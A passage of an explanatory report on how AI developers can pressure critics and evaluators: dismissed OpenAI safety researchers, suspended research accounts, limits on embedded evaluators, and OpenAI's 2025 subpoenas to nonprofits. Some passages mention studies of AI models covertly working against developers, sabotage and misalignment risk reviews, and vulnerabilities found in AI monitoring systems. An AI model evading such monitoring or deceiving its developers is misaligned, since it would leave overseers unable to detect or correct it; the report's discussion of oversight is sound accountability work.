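Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, that their jobs involved sensitive information, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. They disagree about almost everything needed to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

| Question | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, the rules were clear and each of them broke them more than once | No, they kept to the norms of the time, and the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation |
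| Did they share confidential information with outsiders? | It says they mishandled sensitive information, but not what or how | They deny it |
| Did senior people know about the outside contacts? | No public answer | Balesni says he was in discussion with board members and top executives, and checked with his managers |
| Why did the company dismiss them? | It could no longer trust them | Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |

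The disagreement may partly be about what counts as confidential information. Korbak's job was to help METR investigate an incident inside OpenAI, so he must have discussed internal matters with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. Both could honestly believe that they never passed on anything confidential, and a security officer with a stricter definition could honestly disagree.

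OpenAI has never publicly explained its case against each person. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally, and that it concerned how he had communicated with METR. The letter mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody raised with them. Still, OpenAI's explanation has not obviously changed. Its first statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Nolan, mentioned both "accessing" and "handling" sensitive information, which fits both Wang's account of the email and Korbak's account of METR.

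### What would show retaliation

Neither side has pointed to an instance of any of the three publicly criticising OpenAI before losing their jobs. If the company punished them for criticism, it was probably for what they argued internally or for helping outsiders find faults. That would still be retaliation, whether or not the law protected them.

The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats other people who do the same things. For example, if the company searched everyone's phones and found 30 employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders, the rule would explain dismissing all 30. It would look like an excuse if the company dismissed only the three who worked on monitorability and took no action against the other 27, who worked in sales and engineering. OpenAI has not said how many phones it inspected or how it chose them.

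How the investigation started also matters. It would support OpenAI's account if it began with the leak to *The Information* and the evidence then led to these three, but the researchers' account if it began with a manager's complaint about Balesni's campaign for industry-wide limits. Internal messages could show how it began, but the public is unlikely to see them unless a court or regulator demands them.

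A written rule about Signal or contact with evaluators, dated before the summer, would also strengthen OpenAI's case. If the company wrote the rule afterwards, or had let managers approve exceptions, the three would have good reason to feel cheated, though such unfairness can come from confusion as easily as from revenge. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without revealing anything about their case.

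Retaliation is possible but unproven on present evidence. OpenAI has chosen not to publish its findings, perhaps to protect secrets or the privacy of the people it dismissed, and employers rarely discuss such cases in detail. The researchers have given far more specifics, but they have an obvious interest in how the dismissals are seen.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz relays, closely resembles Balesni's. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive information. He also thought that his earlier memo to the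 board about poor security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised with the board led to his dismissal.

The Decoder also suggests that office politics may have played a part in the dismissal, since Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had helped in the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. If so, the dismissal is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats safety concerns.

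The similarity between the 2024 and 2026 cases could fit either of two explanations. OpenAI may always have applied a strict rule about sharing documents, which safety researchers keep breaking because their field depends on outside comment, or it may use the rule against people whose opinions it dislikes.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive responsible for safety policy who had opposed the planned release of erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The alleged offence had nothing to do with secrets or with her objection to the product. It might be the genuine reason for her dismissal, but a company looking for a pretext would also want an unrelated one. Outsiders can't tell which it was without the complaint or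 any findings from an investigation. The public learned of her objection only after she had lost her job, which shows how opposition inside a company can go unseen.

### Staff who dissented and kept their jobs

A typical act of dissent may have no visible consequence, although dismissals make news. The largest known example of dissent is "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 open letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed. OpenAI did dismiss Wang, who had coined the term "pacing". But even if all three dismissed researchers signed the letter, they made up less than 1% of the signatories. Nobody has published a follow-up on the others' jobs or promotions.

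Korbak and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. They write that until the week of their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. People with a grievance had little reason to invent this praise, although it also helps their argument that the company had suddenly changed the rules.

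Joshua Achiam, who had feared for his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas, stayed at the company. In early 2026 it broke up the mission alignment team that he led, moved its seven employees to other teams and gave him the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The change could be seen as sidelining a critic or as a promotion. No public evidence connects it to his post about the subpoenas, and it also affected six colleagues who had not written the post.

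Some employees raise concerns privately. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. Constantin reports that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The report does not mention any penalty for the employees. Their warning went unheeded, however, which may discourage people from speaking up even if they feel safe from retaliation.

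Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic staff publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. There are no reports that the company punished any of them, but only about three months have passed, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a missed promotion.

These people took smaller risks than the ones who lost their jobs. Signing an industry-wide petition is a mild form of dissent, and so is agreeing with one's own chief executive, as Hubinger largely did. Achiam attacked a specific decision by his employer, but he was expressing an opinion about something already public. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni had all dealt directly with outsiders about internal work. An OpenAI employee looking at these cases could reasonably conclude that it is fairly safe to express opinions but dangerous to share evidence. That employee might sign the next petition and still hesitate to tell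 an evaluator which test to look at.

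## Terms of service, suspended accounts and controlled access to models

An AI developer can decide whether people outside the company may use its models. This applies to both independent researchers with customer accounts and evaluators the developer invites in.

### How a safety test can break the rules

A developer's terms of service require customers to follow a usage policy, which lists what they must not ask the model to do. Longpre and colleagues explain that these policies generally forbid more than the law does, and that breaking the policy also breaks the terms. The developer can then close the customer's account or take legal action.

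Much safety testing consists of asking a model for things its developer forbids. A researcher can test whether a chatbot will write racist abuse by asking for it many times, in different words, and counting how often the chatbot complies. If the developer's usage policy bans requests for hate speech, the first request may breach it. A ban on getting round a model's safeguards causes the same problem, because researchers have to try to get round the safeguards to find out whether they work.

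A company with hundreds of millions of users can't have its staff read every conversation, so it needs software to pick out suspicious accounts. The software can examine what a customer asked for, but the customer's reason is much harder to detect. If a service has 1,000 customers who want the model to write abuse and 10 researchers testing whether it will, a filter that catches 90% of both groups will suspend 900 abusers and nine researchers. Leaving aside other customers suspended by mistake, 99% of those suspensions hit the intended people, so the company might reasonably be pleased with the filter. The nine researchers would have been suspended without anyone at the company reviewing their accounts or considering whether they had criticised it.

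An automated suspension is not retaliation, although the researcher loses just as much access and may well suspect that it is. The outcome of an appeal is better evidence of motive than the suspension itself. If an employee reads the researcher's explanation and still refuses to restore the account, a person has made that decision, and outsiders can ask why. At a company with no appeals process, a critic may never find out whether a person or a program closed the account.

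### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, but not xAI. They checked whether outsiders could connect their own programs to each company's model, whether anyone could see more than the model's finished answers, and whether researchers could apply for special access. They also checked whether each company rewarded people for reporting security flaws, promised not to sue researchers, disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, gave reasons when it acted against a user, and heard appeals.

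Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four. They also concluded that the terms of six of the seven companies prohibited many of the methods outsiders had already used to find flaws in models. They did not name Cohere on this point.

Some companies had promised not to sue security researchers, but these promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a flaw that lets a stranger into someone's account. They did not protect researchers who got a model to produce abuse or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who had embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's judgment for legal protection.

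OpenAI extended the promise in its policy to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the study, which criticised its rules. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

Several companies also offered researchers special access, sometimes with free credits. But the programmes often didn't tell applicants that they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. A person who depends on such a contact has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company has never asked for that.

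The rules seem to have influenced what researchers studied. Much outside testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Researchers might also choose milder subjects, such as offensive text rather than offensive pictures. Some shared their results only with close contacts because they weren't sure what they could safely publish.

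This evidence about behaviour comes from informal discussions among the study's authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that their sample left out people whom the rules had deterred from doing safety research at all, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. But people who had run into trouble were probably more likely to join a paper on the subject. The study shows that some researchers were worried and changed their plans, but it can't show how many.

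The comparison is now nearly three years old, and the companies have replaced the models it covered. The general problem still seems to exist, since the California report in 2025 and *Frontier AI Auditing* in 2026 both treated it as unsolved. Neither establishes what a particular company allows today, so a researcher planning a test would need to check the current terms, including any clauses on reverse engineering and competing models. Training a small model on a large one's answers, for example, can be a way to study the large model or to copy it.

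### The accounts that companies suspended

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspensions followed published criticism or only a request that broke the company's rules.

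The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and one of the study's co-authors. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". VentureBeat confirms that Midjourney suspended Southen's account after he shared images made with the system. According to Longpre and colleagues, the company did this repeatedly, without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was also difficult because Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses.

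An automated filter might explain some of the suspensions, since Southen had to generate suspicious images to show that the system would make them. But a filter wouldn't explain why Midjourney also updated its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. In those terms, Midjourney warned customers who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

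Midjourney had a reason to write such a clause regardless of Southen, because customers who infringe copyright could expose it to expensive claims. The clause is still a serious problem for critics, who may have to reproduce protected work to prove that the system copies it. Southen's case is therefore suggestive evidence of retaliation, but proving it would require Midjourney's internal records.

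Midjourney's terms also make a suspension hard to contest. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to terms of service, quotes a clause that lets the company close an account "with or without cause, and with or without notice". Clauses like this are common in consumer contracts. A company that relies on one doesn't have to give the critic any accusation to disprove.

Downloading a model avoids account suspension but not every contractual risk. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta's licence for Llama 2 withdrew permission to use the model from people who used its outputs in intellectual property lawsuits. Meta could not remotely delete a researcher's copy, but the researcher would have lost the right to use it.

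### What developers control when they invite evaluators

Contracted evaluators have permission to test, so they don't have to worry that a filter will flag them as abusers. In return, they let the developer set many of the conditions of their work.

How much the developer lets evaluators see is probably the most important of these conditions. Until recently, outside organisations often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. The worst failures may also happen while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and they can depend on how well the company monitors it. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't criticise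 any of this, so a developer can limit criticism without editing a report.

Evaluators also need time, although a few weeks can be enough to find flaws. In March 2026 a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The summer test of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research also took three weeks. Short deadlines are a bigger problem when evaluators find nothing, because they can't tell whether the system is sound or they stopped too soon.

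Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model are allowed to know about its abilities or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are sensible because a leak could harm the developer and end the evaluator's access. But they can also hide the test from colleagues who might have spotted a mistake or argued for a harsher conclusion.

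Before publication, a developer may have the right to veto a report, remove passages or ask for a delay. A veto is the most direct of these powers, but redactions can also do a lot of damage to a technical report, where the evidence matters as much as the conclusions. Delays matter because companies replace their models every few months, and a warning has little practical use once the company has withdrawn the model.

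The developer can also decline to invite the evaluator back, even without a contract clause allowing it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

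METR has some protection from this pressure. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive a quarrel with one developer. But if it lost access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal records, it couldn't buy that access from another organisation.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. The company brought six METR employees into its offices, gave them company equipment and let them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators*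 (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, who get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each agreement has a different scope.

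| Agreement | The evaluator's work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff with employee-like access assess risks | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
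| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | The same, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs confirmation of what employees say |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
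| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers examine models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Transluce gave the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. If the two disagree over a redaction, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted findings in any case.

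The ban on publishing results about internal models amounts to a veto over part of Transluce's work. Its staff will have access to at least one such model, and if they find that it deceives people, they can tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep an unreleased product secret, but the leading companies' most capable models are often unreleased.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish information from conversations with employees only if it has a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from mistaken offhand remarks, but it could also keep Apollo from publishing a true account that no document confirms. If OpenAI refuses to provide a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits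 the conclusions.

OpenAI also controls which of its employees can talk freely to Apollo. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to know about the conversation. The rule took effect weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

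Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking to staff matters because "they tell you what you're missing". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessment, responded to the general criticism by saying that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

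The assessors have been candid about these limits. Transluce said in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work publicly as essential to the deal. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose role looked to him a lot like contract work.

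Under the stated terms, METR has more freedom at Anthropic than the four assessors have at OpenAI. It is too early to compare the results fairly, because Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December and Apollo's pilot runs for four months.

### Does access buy silence?

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of these risks, because METR depended on the company for information and criticised it repeatedly. Its earlier reports also describe in some detail how Anthropic controlled that information.

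In October 2025, while reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument might depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so readers had to trust METR on that part of the review. In March 2026, it reviewed another Anthropic sabotage risk report, from which the company had removed five passages before publication. METR had seen all five and judged whether the company's stated reasons for removing them were fair (METR, 2026). Anthropic had withheld one passage as intellectual property. METR found no intellectual property in it but agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

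METR was much more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic was expected to correct the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

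The most severe criticism came on 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

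METR had begun this review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither. METR made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions, so in this case having access did not keep it from publishing them.

Sixteen days later METR published two more reports, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

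METR also used what it had learned in private to make a criticism that an outsider who had seen only Anthropic's public report couldn't have made. In that report, published in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put the figure just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

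METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of the report's argument on trust. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts would want to see it.

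Neither company has obviously punished METR for criticism. Anthropic gave it deeper access five months after the harsh review in May. OpenAI named METR as an assessor in November, less than a month after METR and Redwood published the weaknesses they found in its monitoring. METR's continued work at Anthropic is weaker evidence of how the company responded to the October review, because the new access had already begun when that review came out. A better test will be whether Anthropic renews the arrangement.

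METR's list of its work shows no sign that a developer withdrew METR's access over criticism, but a list of published work wouldn't show when a developer did not invite an evaluator. Redwood, for example, helped find the weaknesses at OpenAI but was not one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November. Outsiders can't tell whether Redwood didn't want the job, OpenAI wanted other skills, or OpenAI had become wary of Redwood after the dispute over its dismissed researchers' Signal chats.

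METR is also an unusually hard evaluator to drop, because journalists and politicians know it and would notice if Anthropic sent METR's staff away after a critical review. A small group with one contract lacks that protection and may soften a report without being asked.

Even METR has not yet had to report that a valuable new model was too dangerous to use. In May, October and November 2026 it criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, so Anthropic could publish the reviews without having to delay or withdraw a product. A finding that a model was too dangerous would cost the company far more and give it a much stronger reason to use its remaining powers over the evaluator.

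## Subpoenas, lawsuits and other legal exposure for outside critics

An AI developer can use the courts against outside critics, whom it can't dismiss and who may not need an account that it could suspend. In the largest known example, OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 to at least seven nonprofits, most or all of which had criticised its plans to restructure.

### How a third-party subpoena works

Before a US lawsuit reaches trial, each side can demand evidence from the other in a stage called discovery. A third-party subpoena extends that power to people outside the case and can cover their private emails and text messages. In federal court, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena without a judge reading it first.

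The evidence a subpoena demands has to be relevant to the lawsuit, and the work of producing it has to be proportionate. No judge checks this in advance, so recipients have to challenge an excessive demand themselves. The simplest way is to send a written objection to the lawyers who issued the subpoena, normally within 14 days. The recipient can then withhold the documents unless those lawyers persuade a judge to order their release. Recipients can also ask a judge to cancel ("quash") the subpoena or narrow it. They can't safely ignore it, because a court can punish them for contempt.

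*Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) contains the usual arguments against having to testify. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted to question Mann, a founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI. His lawyers argued that he was not a party to the case and knew nothing unique, that the plaintiffs hadn't tried to get the same information from OpenAI, and that testifying would be an undue burden given his personal responsibilities. If he did have to testify, they asked the judge to limit the length and scope of the questioning.

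Advocacy groups can also argue that the First Amendment protects freedom of association. US courts can refuse demands for a group's donor list or private strategy discussions on this ground if disclosure would scare people away from the group. Courts do sometimes block subpoenas to nonprofits, as reported in Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). That subpoena came from a state attorney general, however, and a company defending itself in a lawsuit may find it easier to justify its demands.

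AI developers also receive demands for evidence. In September 2026 a judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence to authors and publishers who were suing Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). The procedure is the same for everyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic have lawyers on staff to handle it, while one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had a single employee.

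### Whom OpenAI subpoenaed and what it wanted

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued to stop it from turning its business into a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025. It accused Musk of undermining its fundraising with "misleading" media attacks and a "sham bid" of about $97 billion for the company, and in August a judge let those claims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a possible reason to investigate its other critics, because if Musk had secretly paid for their campaigns, the payments might help prove that he was harassing the company.

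In early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. On 19 August a process server knocked on Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was away, so two 15-page subpoenas reached him by email, one for him and one for the Midas Project, of which he was the only employee. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, found that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas:

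- Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53;
- the Midas Project, which helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's evolution;
- the San Francisco Foundation, which wanted California's attorney general to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent;
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST);
- Ekō, which had campaigned against the restructuring;
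- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI;
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

Some individuals also received subpoenas. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, received one in August, and the institute received another on 2 October. Jeffrey Gardner, a New York tutor for the law school entrance test, was also subpoenaed. He lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, and OpenAI called him a "prop" used to hide the identity of one of its opponents. Gardner said the company was named after a street he used to live on, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which summarised reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

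OpenAI's Jason Kwon published the nine requests to Encode, and Mowshowitz reprinted them. Five concerned any links between Musk and Encode, such as a role in founding it, donations, or coordination over its public statements. Two of the five also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Another request concerned attempts to buy OpenAI.

The other three requests were much broader. OpenAI asked Encode to identify all its funders, with the date and amount of each contribution, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance or structure. It also asked for everything about SB 53 or the bill's potential impact on OpenAI, whether or not it involved Musk. California's legislature was still considering the bill when the subpoena arrived.

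The Midas Project received similar questions about funders and governance, but none about SB 53. Johnston said answering them would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. LASST reportedly received requests about SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring.

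These requests could have exposed people who had received no subpoena. *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees who, unlike Johnston, had not chosen to criticise the company publicly, and OpenAI was asking for records that could identify them. A current employee who read about the subpoenas could reasonably wonder whether a message to the Midas Project would reach OpenAI's lawyers.

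### Kwon's explanation and the objections to it

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits. He also defended the wording of the SB 53 request, saying lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents on a subject and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce. He thought people were fixating on one word and ignoring hundreds of others that showed the company's real concern was Musk.

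The recipients denied any such backing. Calvin said Musk didn't fund Encode and that the two sides had never spoken. Johnston told Field that the Midas Project's public tax filing would have shown income of less than $75,000 the previous year, so to fund the group Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. Michael Page, the former litigator, pointed out that Encode's brief in the Musk case had already disclosed who funded it. He added that Encode, the Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had all publicly criticised Musk.

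OpenAI had more reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had given the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. A donation made ten years earlier is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but a lawyer defending OpenAI would want to ask about any more recent donations.

Kwon's explanation therefore covers the questions about Musk much better than the ones about SB 53 and the other funders. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even the questions about Musk's funding were "really hard" to connect to the lawsuit. He thought the approach might suit a fight between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Lee was exaggerating by calling the tactics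 "scorched-earth".

Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the subpoenas from inside OpenAI, agreed with Kwon about Musk, writing that "Elon is certainly out to get us". But he thought OpenAI could fight Musk with material that was already public and should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". In his view, power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. If he is right, perhaps no one at OpenAI set out to intimidate anybody.

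### What OpenAI obtained

Encode refused to hand anything over, and its lawyers sent a formal objection. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said that OpenAI had "not said anything since". Kwon gave a slightly different account, describing civil exchanges in which Calvin's lawyers said some of the documents didn't exist and refused to answer other requests. By mid-October 2025 he was saying that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

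Johnston found a lawyer and learned that he didn't have to produce everything. By the time he spoke to Field, he had avoided handing over the full set, so he may have provided some documents. The other five groups don't seem to have said what they gave OpenAI.

No court seems to have ruled publicly on the subpoenas to the nonprofits, but the judge handling discovery in the Musk case had doubts about how much OpenAI was requesting. OpenAI had also sought documents from Meta about Musk's bid, and Meta asked the judge to refuse (Malay Mail, 2025). In late August the judge blocked, for the time being, further discovery about the bid and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it (Koenig, 2025). Field quotes the judge as reconsidering an earlier permission after "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was pursuing.

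This ruling weakened OpenAI's requests to Encode about Meta and the bid. It did not decide whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53, so Calvin's claim that the company "had no legal right" to his messages is plausible but untested. The Musk case went to trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

OpenAI's apparent decision not to pursue Encode in court is hard to interpret. It may have only wanted to know about Musk and accepted Encode's denial. But if it wanted to frighten its critics, the subpoenas had already done that, so it would have had little reason to ask a sceptical judge for help.

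### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, a large sum for such a small group. He called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". A sheriff's deputy had come to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Kwon said the visit shouldn't have been a surprise because someone had phoned ahead to arrange it, but Calvin recalled being so taken aback that he fist-bumped the deputy.

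After the subpoenas, Johnston applied for insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The effect could outlast the subpoena, because an uninsured one-person organisation has to think about how it would pay for its defence before it publishes anything a large company might dislike.

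The subpoenas also took attention away from the groups' work. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that people were discussing the subpoenas "instead of a story of what's really at stake here", meaning the restructuring. The publicity probably made Encode and the Midas Project better known, but not all the recipients wanted this kind of publicity.

At least two of the recipients are still active. Johnston gave another interview about the episode the following year and said it was "a bit scary" that OpenAI had his address, as Landymore reported for Futurism. In July 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Musk's AI company is challenging a California law on AI transparency. Neither fact shows whether sources or donors have become more cautious about dealing with them.

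### Five grounds on which a developer could sue

OpenAI did not accuse the nonprofits of breaking the law. A lawsuit against a critic would be more serious, because the critic could owe damages. In the United States, a developer could sue under five main legal theories.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | The critic's main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The critic accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | A court can't enforce the term, or the breach caused no loss |
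| Computer misuse | The critic got into a computer, or part of one, without permission, and this caused at least $5,000 of loss | The critic had permission to use the system, even if they broke a rule about how |
| Bypassing technical locks | The critic got round a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | There was no such lock, or an exemption applies |
| Theft of trade secrets | The information was valuable because it was secret, the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and the critic acquired, used or disclosed it improperly | The information was public, or the critic worked it out by lawful means |
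| Defamation | The critic published a false and damaging statement of fact, and was at fault in doing so | The statement was true, or was an opinion |

There seems to be no public case of an AI developer suing a critic on any of these grounds. The nearest examples come from disputes with competitors, a newspaper's lawsuit and other kinds of technology company.

### Contracts

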